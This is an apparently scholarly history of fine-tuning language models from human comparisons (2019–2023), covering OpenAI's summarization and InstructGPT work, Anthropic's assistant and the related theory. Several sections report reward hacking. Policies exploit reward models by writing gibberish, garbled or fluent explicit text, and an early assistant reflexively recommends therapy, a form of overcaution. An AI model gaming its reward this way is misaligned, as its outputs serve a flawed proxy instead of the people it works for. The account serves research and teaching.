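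One of the conference's reviewers called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, and another considered the contribution "rather incremental". A third wrote that the paper offered "little theory and no guarantees" but recommended accepting it because the problem was important, the experiments were sound and the results were promising. This reviewer also predicted that the paper would attract a lot of attention.

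## Fine-tuning language models on comparisons, 2019–2020

The robots and Atari players of 2017 started from random behavior, but a language model can already write fluent text before training on comparisons. That training can improve the ability or damage it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and collected the comparisons differently.

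Both teams kept the basic design of Christiano and colleagues but dropped the ensemble of reward models, the use of disagreement among those models to choose questions, and the 10% allowance for careless answers.

### Picking the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues set four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The others were to summarize news articles and posts from the website Reddit. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and a person picked the best. Reading a long prompt takes time, and a choice among four responses can provide up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a pair. The reward model r minimizes

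loss = −average of log [e^r(x, y_b) / Σ e^r(x, yᵢ)]

where x is the prompt, y_b is the response that the person picked, and the sum covers all four responses. (The paper leaves out the minus sign.) This is Luce's choice model, with e^r as the strength of each response. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the predicted chance that a person picks the first response is 48%.

Four responses from one model to the same prompt can easily include near-duplicates, which pose the same problem for Luce's axiom as the red and blue buses. Ziegler and colleagues did not test the axiom.

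Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so the scores needed normalizing. When most scores were 7s and 8s, careless labelers could pass the quality checks with simple strategies. Scores also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing outputs. These observations support the argument that a rater's standard shifts over time, though Ziegler and colleagues did not measure the drift.

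### A reward model built from a language model

The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a new, randomly initialized final layer that outputs a single number. The copy already distinguishes many features of text, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it which features people prefer. This model scores the whole response at once, whereas the 2017 reward model scored each step and added up the results.

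Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but could not make it work. The policy trained on two million responses, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Maintaining the reward model's performance would have required many passes over the same labels, which leads to overfitting. They therefore used two separate networks and trained the reward model on each label only once per training run.

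### The KL penalty

The policy trains on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates response y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the corresponding probability for the reference policy. The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, equals β times the KL divergence.

Suppose the policy generates a 75-token summary and gives each token twice the probability that the reference policy does. The log ratio is 75 log 2, or about 52. With β at 0.03, the value used for Reddit summaries, the penalty is 1.56. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the reference policy's responses had a standard deviation of 1, so this summary would need a reward about 1.5 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty.

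They gave three reasons for the penalty:

- It encourages varied responses, because concentrating all the probability on a few responses raises the divergence.
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.
- In the style tasks, it helps define the goal. Labelers judged only the style, and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

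In one test without the penalty, the reward came from a program that predicted whether a product review was positive. The policy learned to write nearly the same string of disconnected words after every prompt, and the program rated the output 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output still produced gibberish. To produce coherent text, the policy also needed an incentive to write text that was likely under the reference policy.

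A programming error that reversed the sign of the reward provided an accidental second test. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still favored natural language while the policy was trained toward the lowest-rated content. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

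The penalty did not come from research on preferences. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to train a network that composed melodies, with rules of music theory as the reward. They maximized

expected reward / c − KL divergence

Multiplying by c gives the formula used in RLHF, with c in place of β. The rules covered only part of what makes a melody good, and the penalty preserved what the network had learned from real music. Jaques and colleagues took the idea of the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system maximizes reward while staying close to a given policy.

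*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied the penalty to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of conversations. The rewards came from signs such as the sentiment of people's replies and the length of the conversation. Because the chatbot could not try new replies during training, it might overestimate the value of replies unlike those in the data. The penalty steered it towards realistic replies.

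Both OpenAI teams did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. Many small updates can add up to a large change, but the KL penalty depends on the total distance from the starting model. Models trained with the same β sometimes ended up at quite different distances, so in the style tasks Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, the best policy has a known formula, which DPO later used.

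### Good results on style, copied sentences in summaries

Five thousand labels were enough for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. A model trained on 20,000 labels did about equally well. For positive tone, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained using the review-rating program 77% of the time.

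Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to fine-tune GPT-2 to write summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The table compares it with three other versions of GPT-2. The team judged accuracy on 30 summaries from each model on each dataset.

| Training | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, news |
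|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Comparisons | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries, then comparisons | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements but did not mention copying, which favored models that copied over models that paraphrased badly. But labelers also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, and accuracy does not explain this, because the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main message. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers wanted to work fast, and they could check very quickly whether a summary copied the source. They even preferred the first three sentences of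 the source to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

Agreement rates are further evidence of this problem. For Reddit summaries, two researchers chose the same best response 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. Random choice would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for researchers and labelers, apparently by mistake.) More labels would have made the reward model better at predicting the labelers' choices, but a bound on sample complexity does not account for the difference between those choices and what the researchers wanted.

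### Why the team gave up online collection

The summarization models learned from online data. During training, the system kept sending the policy's latest summaries to labelers, and it retrained the reward model 19 times. Ziegler and colleagues expected a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs to become unreliable as the policy changed. This had happened on Pong when Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons before training.

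To test this, they trained another model on 60,000 labels that all came from the original GPT-2's summaries. In the style tasks, online and offline data had worked equally well. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the online version 71% of the time according to the introduction, but 64% according to the table of results. The paper does not explain the difference. Each comparison in the table covers 1,024 posts, so the choice of posts alone would rarely produce a gap this large if both figures described the same two models. One figure may come from a different evaluation or an earlier draft. For news articles, labelers preferred the online version 65% of the time.

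Differences between training runs are a larger source of uncertainty. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. More data should not make a model worse, so this result suggests that chance can shift a preference rate by ten points or more. The online version's lead of 14 points over an even split is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, that lead appeared on both datasets, and the offline model's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

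Ziegler and colleagues concluded that summarization needed online data for the best results, but they decided to stop collecting it this way, for three reasons:

- **Software.** Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all ran together in one distributed system. An error in any part stopped the whole process.
- **Debugging.** It was hard to change one part and test it separately. The team often switched to offline training to find an error, then switched back.
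- **Quality control.** Labels usually had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after training had ended.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed batched collection as a compromise between online and offline collection. The team would collect comparisons of the original model's outputs, train the reward model, and keep it fixed while training the policy. It would then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat. Labelers would still judge what the policy had learned, but only between training runs, so the team would have days or weeks to check the labelers' work.

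Regret and sample complexity don't measure the extra work that complicated software creates or the time it takes to notice a careless worker. A dueling-bandit algorithm such as RUCB chooses each pair after seeing the result of the previous one, which suits a search engine that gets clicks automatically. With paid labelers, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is a burden.

Active query selection is still possible with batches. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that the reward model learns by ordinary supervised training, so developers could use any existing method for choosing a batch of examples to label from the unlimited pool the policy can generate. They cited, but did not test, methods that select examples by the model's uncertainty, by their expected effect on its weights, or by how much they differ from examples already labeled.

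### Nearly 65,000 pairs, in batches

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches and replaced the choice among four with pairs. Their reward model minimizes

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

which is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. Labelers also marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred. The policies had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and first learned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

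The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Labelers compared summaries from several versions of the model, human-written summaries, and summaries that a reward model had scored highest out of up to 512 candidates. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They acknowledged that they had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from, and did "what seemed best at the time". Fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

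OpenAI put much more effort into its labelers in 2020 than it had in 2019. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush. It trained them, gave them regular feedback and let them ask questions in a shared chat room. On one set of pairs, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

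Most pairs got only one judgment. Using the majority of three judgments would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the cost per pair. Leaving out the less confident answers made the reward model worse.

Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The larger model trained on comparisons reached about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. These results do not show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality summaries to imitate.

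The larger model copied slightly less than the version trained only on human summaries. We can't credit this to the batches alone, because the team had also improved the labeling and started from a model trained on human summaries, a step that had already reduced copying on Reddit from 71% to 6% of sentences in the 2019 experiments. Later research continued to use the Reddit task, including *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study with public code and models.

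Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to measure the effect of more data. Accuracy on new comparisons rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of the model's size and by about 1.1 with each doubling of the data. At that rate, a selection method that made each comparison as useful as two random ones would have added only about one point of accuracy, though it could have halved the labeling needed for the same result.

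### When the policy optimizes too far

A reward model with good average accuracy can still make errors that a policy can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary, the smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts were about relationships, and many of those do ask for advice.

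To see how far they could optimize a policy, the team trained several against an earlier reward model with different values of β. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty became weaker, the predicted reward continued to rise but people's ratings fell, until predicted reward was negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of these policies, with a KL divergence of about 250, began its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of other posts used many of the same misspelled phrases. The final policies, trained with β = 0.05, had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

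KL divergence is only a rough guide to this kind of damage. The team also tried generating N summaries with the imitation model and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward, which requires no reinforcement learning. The divergence is then

log N − (N − 1)/N

or only 5.2 for 512 summaries. At the same average reward, labelers found this method's summaries about as good as those from PPO, although the PPO policies had moved further from the starting model. A limit on the divergence that suits one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another, and Stiennon and colleagues located the turning point by asking people to judge the summaries.

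The next batch gave the reward model some chance to correct its errors, because it included about 8,300 pairs in which both summaries came from one of two policies trained against the earlier reward model, with divergences of about 9 and 19. No pairs came from the policy with a divergence of 250, so the final reward model's training data had no examples of that policy's garbled summaries.

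## InstructGPT, 2022

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions of almost any kind, from requests for stories to questions about code. The 2020 models only summarized text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and used the same three stages as Stiennon and colleagues: imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

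### Forty contractors and three sets of prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked responses. Researchers looked for people whose answers matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

Most prompts for the last two stages came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. The team removed prompts with the same long opening, kept at most 200 per user, and filtered out personal information. Labelers also wrote prompts, because customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

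| Stage | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT was trained on roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 46% of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data asked for a piece of writing, 11% for ideas and 4% for a summary.

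### From one ranking to 36 pairs

Labelers ranked several responses at once because this produced comparisons faster. The reward model has 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter model might have predicted the labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For each ranking, the reward model minimizes

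loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where the sum runs over the pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry loss of 2020, averaged so that a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. (The paper prints an average in place of the sum, which would divide by the number of pairs twice.) Labelers could also declare ties. Christiano and colleagues had used ties to pull two scores together, but the InstructGPT team dropped them.

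A ranking of nine responses gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, but the eight pairs of neighbors determine the other 28. This violates the Bradley–Terry assumption that judgments are independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 separate comparisons could carry 36 bits. Errors are also grouped, since a labeler who misreads the best response and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong at once.

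A single ranking also can't show that a labeler's preferences are circular, which would be evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. If a labeler instead judges each pair of three equally good responses independently, the answers form a cycle a quarter of the time.

Because of this dependence, the reward model overfit within a single pass when the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use it in eight separate updates, and the model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

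Ouyang and colleagues therefore kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on new comparisons improved greatly. Training also required less computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once for every pair that included it.

This removes the repetition, but the loss still adds up the log probabilities of the pairs as if the pairs were independent. The Plackett–Luce model would instead give the whole ranking one probability, and theorists later compared this approach with splitting rankings into pairs. Depending on the lengths of the rankings, the 33,207 training prompts produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team removed ties, far more than the number of independent judgments.

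### The zero point and the training objective

The loss does not determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so before reinforcement learning the team shifted all the rewards by a constant that gave the labelers' demonstrations a mean reward of zero. A positive reward then means that a response scores above the average demonstration.

Rewards for different prompts still have no common scale, but in principle this doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

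The policy π then maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + λ × average of log π(t)

The first average covers the policy's responses y to customers' prompts x and includes the KL penalty that earlier OpenAI teams had used. The reference policy ρ is the model trained on demonstrations. The second average covers texts t from GPT-3's original training data, and λ (γ in the paper) sets its weight. The optimizer was PPO.

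If β is 0.02 and the policy gives every token of a 50-token answer 1.5 times the probability that the reference policy does, the penalty is 0.02 × 50 × log 1.5, or about 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers would prefer an answer 60% of the time if its reward were higher than the alternative's by that amount. In a test of different values of β, labelers gave the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones at 0 and at 2.

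InstructGPT added the pretraining term to the 2020 recipe. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests. On DROP, a test of reasoning about short passages, the largest GPT-3 scored 35.3 when the prompt included worked examples. The version trained without the pretraining term scored 27.8, and the version trained with it scored 33.3. On SQuAD, another reading test, the three scores were 69.8, 52.0 and 69.9.

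Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the test scores, even when the team raised β to 100 times its usual value and used GPT-3 itself as the reference policy. In these experiments, which used the smallest model, the reward also fell sharply.

### One prompt, one response, one reward

Ouyang and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as a contextual bandit problem, in which each episode consists of one customer prompt, one response and one reward.

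In a conversation, the prompt contains the transcript so far, and the policy writes only the next reply. If a user describes a problem vaguely, a clarifying question might lead to a much better answer two turns later, but the reward for the question doesn't take that answer into account. The question gets a high reward only if labelers tend to rank such questions above immediate answers.

Anthropic made the same simplification for an assistant designed for conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked one and the chat continued from there. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. But in training, the policy wrote a single reply to each transcript. Training it over several turns would have required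 another model to write the human side, which the team left for later.

The reward model predicted larger gains from training than crowdworkers' choices confirmed. Bai and colleagues found that the simplification explained a significant part of this overestimate. In training, other models had written the earlier replies in each conversation, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared wrote every reply.

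### What labelers preferred, and how often they agreed

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

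Comparisons explain only part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3, because labelers already preferred a model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone over GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. A fairer test of the later training stages is to compare InstructGPT with that demonstration-trained model, and labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. As with the 2020 summarization results, this does not show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both.

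The test prompts came from people using InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data.

The original labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so screening does not seem to have inflated agreement. The team also trained reward models, each on comparisons from a different four-fifths of the labelers. The models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labelers' choices 69.6% of the time.

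Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. If a share p of labelers prefer the first response in a pair, two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible guess about one labeler's choice is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If all pairs were equally hard, agreement of 72.6% would imply a maximum accuracy of about 84%. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum would be 72.6%. Provided that the figures describe similar pairs, the reward models' accuracy of 72.4% was therefore between 0.2 and about 11 points below the maximum. More comparisons could not have raised accuracy above that maximum, regardless of any bound on sample complexity.

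### Checking InstructGPT against its ancestry

Ouyang and colleagues explain that the difference between two responses' rewards represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other. They cite Stiennon and colleagues for the corresponding loss but don't name the Bradley–Terry model. Their references include nothing by Bradley and Terry, Thurstone, Luce or Plackett, and nothing on dueling bandits. They trace RLHF back to 2017 work on robots and Atari players, leaving out earlier preference-based systems such as APRIL.

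A team can use a procedure without citing its origin, so the paper's methods are better evidence of what it borrowed than its references. The paper describes no active query selection. Its prompt filters kept the data varied and protected privacy, but no rule picked the prompts or responses most useful for training the reward model. Close comparisons received no extra attention either, because most comparisons went to only one contractor to save money.

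A single reward model supplied the reward during training, with no measure of its uncertainty. The reward models trained on different groups of labelers could have served as an ensemble, but the team used them only to test whether the results carried over to other people. The error margins in the paper are for evaluation results such as win rates. The paper does not analyze regret or calculate how many rankings would be enough.

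The InstructGPT team could have kept alternating between comparing the current policy's responses and training a new policy, but its data collection was closer to offline. Most comparisons involved responses from models trained only on demonstrations, and some involved responses from policies trained with PPO. As in the earlier experiments, this carries the risk that the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, adds that the initial model's responses mostly deserve low rewards. InstructGPT's win rates show that its reward model was good enough for the amount of training it supported, but not how much fresher comparisons would have helped, because the team did not test this.

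Costs make some of these omissions understandable. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. According to Ouyang and colleagues, collecting the data and running all the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Halving the number of rankings would therefore have saved little relative to the whole project. As in 2017, regret mattered little because paid labelers judged the bad responses. Neither argument applies to confidence estimates, which the team could have used to detect when the policy was producing responses that the reward model had not learned to judge.

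### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic put more effort into fresh comparisons. Bai and colleagues worked mainly with models of 52 billion parameters and collected data in three phases:

1. Crowdworkers compared replies from the initial model, giving 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.
2. The system generated several replies, usually 16, and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. This phase added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.
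3. Crowdworkers compared replies from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness.

Anthropic called the third phase "online", but each update trained a reward model and a policy from scratch on the old and new data. This process was a fast version of the batched collection that Ziegler and colleagues had proposed in 2019.

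The team made the updates because the reward model became less reliable at high scores. In one experiment, the team split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model. Initially, both models gave the policy rising scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model scored it clearly higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. This test can't detect errors that both models share.

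To find out whether newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only data from the first phase, and the other used equal parts from all three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The result supports collecting comparisons of better responses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the second phase. The team also acknowledged that the crowdworkers had probably improved over time.

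Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, which leaves less to compare. The team therefore gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they chose these versions by judgment rather than by a rule for finding the most informative pairs. The second phase selected replies automatically, but it favored high scores rather than informative comparisons.

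The harmlessness data show how much the choice of responses can matter. Crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior, picked the more harmful reply, and continued the conversation from it, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied them. Some early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers pick the best reply in future.

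Bai and colleagues do not cite Bradley and Terry either, but they tested the formula. They grouped comparisons by the gap between the two replies' scores and checked how often the higher-scored reply had won. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the results closely followed the logistic curve. Unlike Bradley's test of fit, this check doesn't need repeated judgments of each pair, but it can't rule out cycles among particular replies.

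They also doubted that gaps add up along a chain. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the model predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, and they expected the true figure to be lower. To see whether such errors explained the reward model's overestimate of its policies, they recalculated the ratings from its choices alone, ignoring the sizes of the gaps. This made no significant difference.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a sample-complexity result was a curve fitted to experiments. For helpfulness data, a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons had an accuracy of roughly

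0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, nearly the same as in the summarization experiments. A reward model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80%, if the trend continued that far and crowdworkers agreed with each other often enough to make 80% possible. The curve has no stated probability of being right, unlike a theorem. It predicts only how well the reward model matches people's choices on similar data, not how good a policy trained against that model will be.

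## Guarantees for learning from preferences and their tests on language models

Most theorems about learning from comparisons over many steps came after the practice they describe. The first regret guarantee appeared in 2019, after the experiments with robots and Atari games. An analysis of the loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model followed in 2023.

### Regret from comparing trajectories

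Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that runs two trajectories per round and incurs regret for both. The problem has a finite number of states and actions. Each combination of a state and an action has a hidden reward, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the rewards and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, it takes three steps:

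1. It draws one possible environment and one possible set of rewards, then computes the best policy for them. It does this twice to get two policies.
2. It runs both policies and asks the user which trajectory is better.
3. It updates both distributions.

While the distributions are wide, the two draws often lead to different policies, so the learner explores. As the distributions narrow, both policies approach the best one.

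With S states, A actions and T steps, the expected regret grows in the long run no faster than

S √(2AT log A)

The proof uses the ratio of the squared regret in each round to the information that the round provides about which policy is best. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret of one of the two policies over N rounds is at most √(ΓUN), where U is the initial uncertainty about the best policy. With h steps per trajectory, there are at most A^(Sh) policies, so U is at most Sh log A. In the long run, the ratio is at most SA/2, so that policy's regret over its T = Nh steps is at most S√(AT log A / 2).

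Novoseller and colleagues needed this approach because the usual proofs for bandits with numerical rewards assume that a learner gets some information about every option that adds to its regret. In their setting, two trajectories add to the regret, but the learner gets information only about the difference between them.

The guarantee does not bound regret after any particular number of rounds. It also assumes that the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in scores. The algorithm still did well on problems with up to 100 states when simulated users followed the logistic curve. A version that estimated the rewards with Gaussian processes often did best, although Novoseller and colleagues had no complete regret proof for it.

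### How many comparisons are enough

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave a bound for a finite number of comparisons. Its algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. In each state, it treats the actions as options in a dueling bandit problem. To compare two actions, it takes each one, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and collects a preference between the resulting trajectories. To reach a rarely visited state, it trains a separate policy with an artificial reward of 1 for getting there.

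For trajectories of H steps, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after at most a constant times

H²SA log(S/δ) / ε²

comparisons. Xu and colleagues counted these separately from steps in the environment because human answers usually cost more. No algorithm can manage with fewer than about SA/ε² comparisons, so the bound is within a factor of about H² of the best possible. If the algorithm uses Beat the Mean to solve the bandit problems, it needs fewer steps in the environment but more comparisons.

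The bound depends on an assumption about how people's judgments of trajectories relate to the quality of policies. Suppose a judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher return. Policy X always gets a return of 2. Policy Y gets 4 with probability 40% and 1 otherwise. Policy Z gets 3 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. Then X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 64% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time. Y has the highest expected return, 2.2, but it usually loses to X because the comparisons don't record how much higher one return is than the other.

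Xu and colleagues proved that such cycles can occur, then ruled them out by assuming that the better policy wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to its advantage in expected return. This assumption holds if the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in returns, but a Bradley–Terry model of trajectories does not guarantee it. If we multiply all the returns in the example by 100, the trajectory with the higher return almost always wins under the logistic curve, and the cycle reappears.

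One of their tests used a 4 × 4 grid in which the learner moves right or down, so each trajectory has six steps. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 660,000 comparisons times an unknown constant. In the experiment, the algorithm had at most 120 episodes, and it almost always found the best policy when the answers were nearly error-free.

### Scores for whole trajectories

A sum of rewards cannot express a preference for washing one's hands before cooking rather than afterward, unless the state records what has already happened. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, allowed scores that depend on the whole trajectory. They assumed that each trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the logistic function converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other.

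In each round, the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood and keeps every policy that could still be the best. It then picks the two remaining policies whose difference in expected features is most uncertain, so that comparing them is informative. Choosing only from plausible policies limits the regret.

The main term of the regret bound is proportional to κd√T, where T is now the number of rounds and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the permitted range. If the learner also has to learn how the environment works, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states and actions. The dependence on d and T is close to the best possible. But the theorem assumes the learner is given the right features, and the learner has to search an enormous set of policies because each action can depend on everything that came before it.

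### An error bound for InstructGPT's loss

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed the simpler contextual bandit problem that OpenAI had set for InstructGPT. The developer collects all comparisons before training. The true reward is a weighted sum of d features,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) lists the features of prompt x and response y, and θ is the list of hidden weights. For a language model, the features can be the numbers that enter its last layer. The developer knows the features and estimates the weights by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

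If the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant that Zhu and colleagues do not specify. The error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gaps, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The remaining quantity, γ, is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap, R:

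γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^−R)

(The statement of the result uses half this gap, but the proof needs the full one.)

A bound of the same form covers a developer who splits rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did, with n as the number of rankings. We can therefore put in InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts. Suppose the reward model has 4,000 features, a plausible width for a network with 6 billion parameters, and take δ = 0.05 and C = 1. The result depends on R:

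| Largest gap, R | How often the best response beats the worst | Bound on the error | Rankings needed for a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.8 | 414,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 7.7 | 7.8 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 52 | 362 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 7,600 | 7.8 trillion |

A reward model that gave every response the same score would have an error of at most R. The bound is larger than R in every row, and for every other value of R too, so with these numbers it can't rule out that OpenAI's reward model was worse than one that scored every response the same.

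With 100 features instead of 4,000, the bound would be informative for R = 1 (0.28) and R = 3 (1.2), but it would be 8.4 for R = 5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually vary in relatively few ways, so 4,000 may overstate the difficulty. However, OpenAI also trained the features, while the theorem treats them as fixed. For reward models that are not linear in their weights, Zhu and colleagues proved only a weaker bound, with a term that does not shrink as the data grow.

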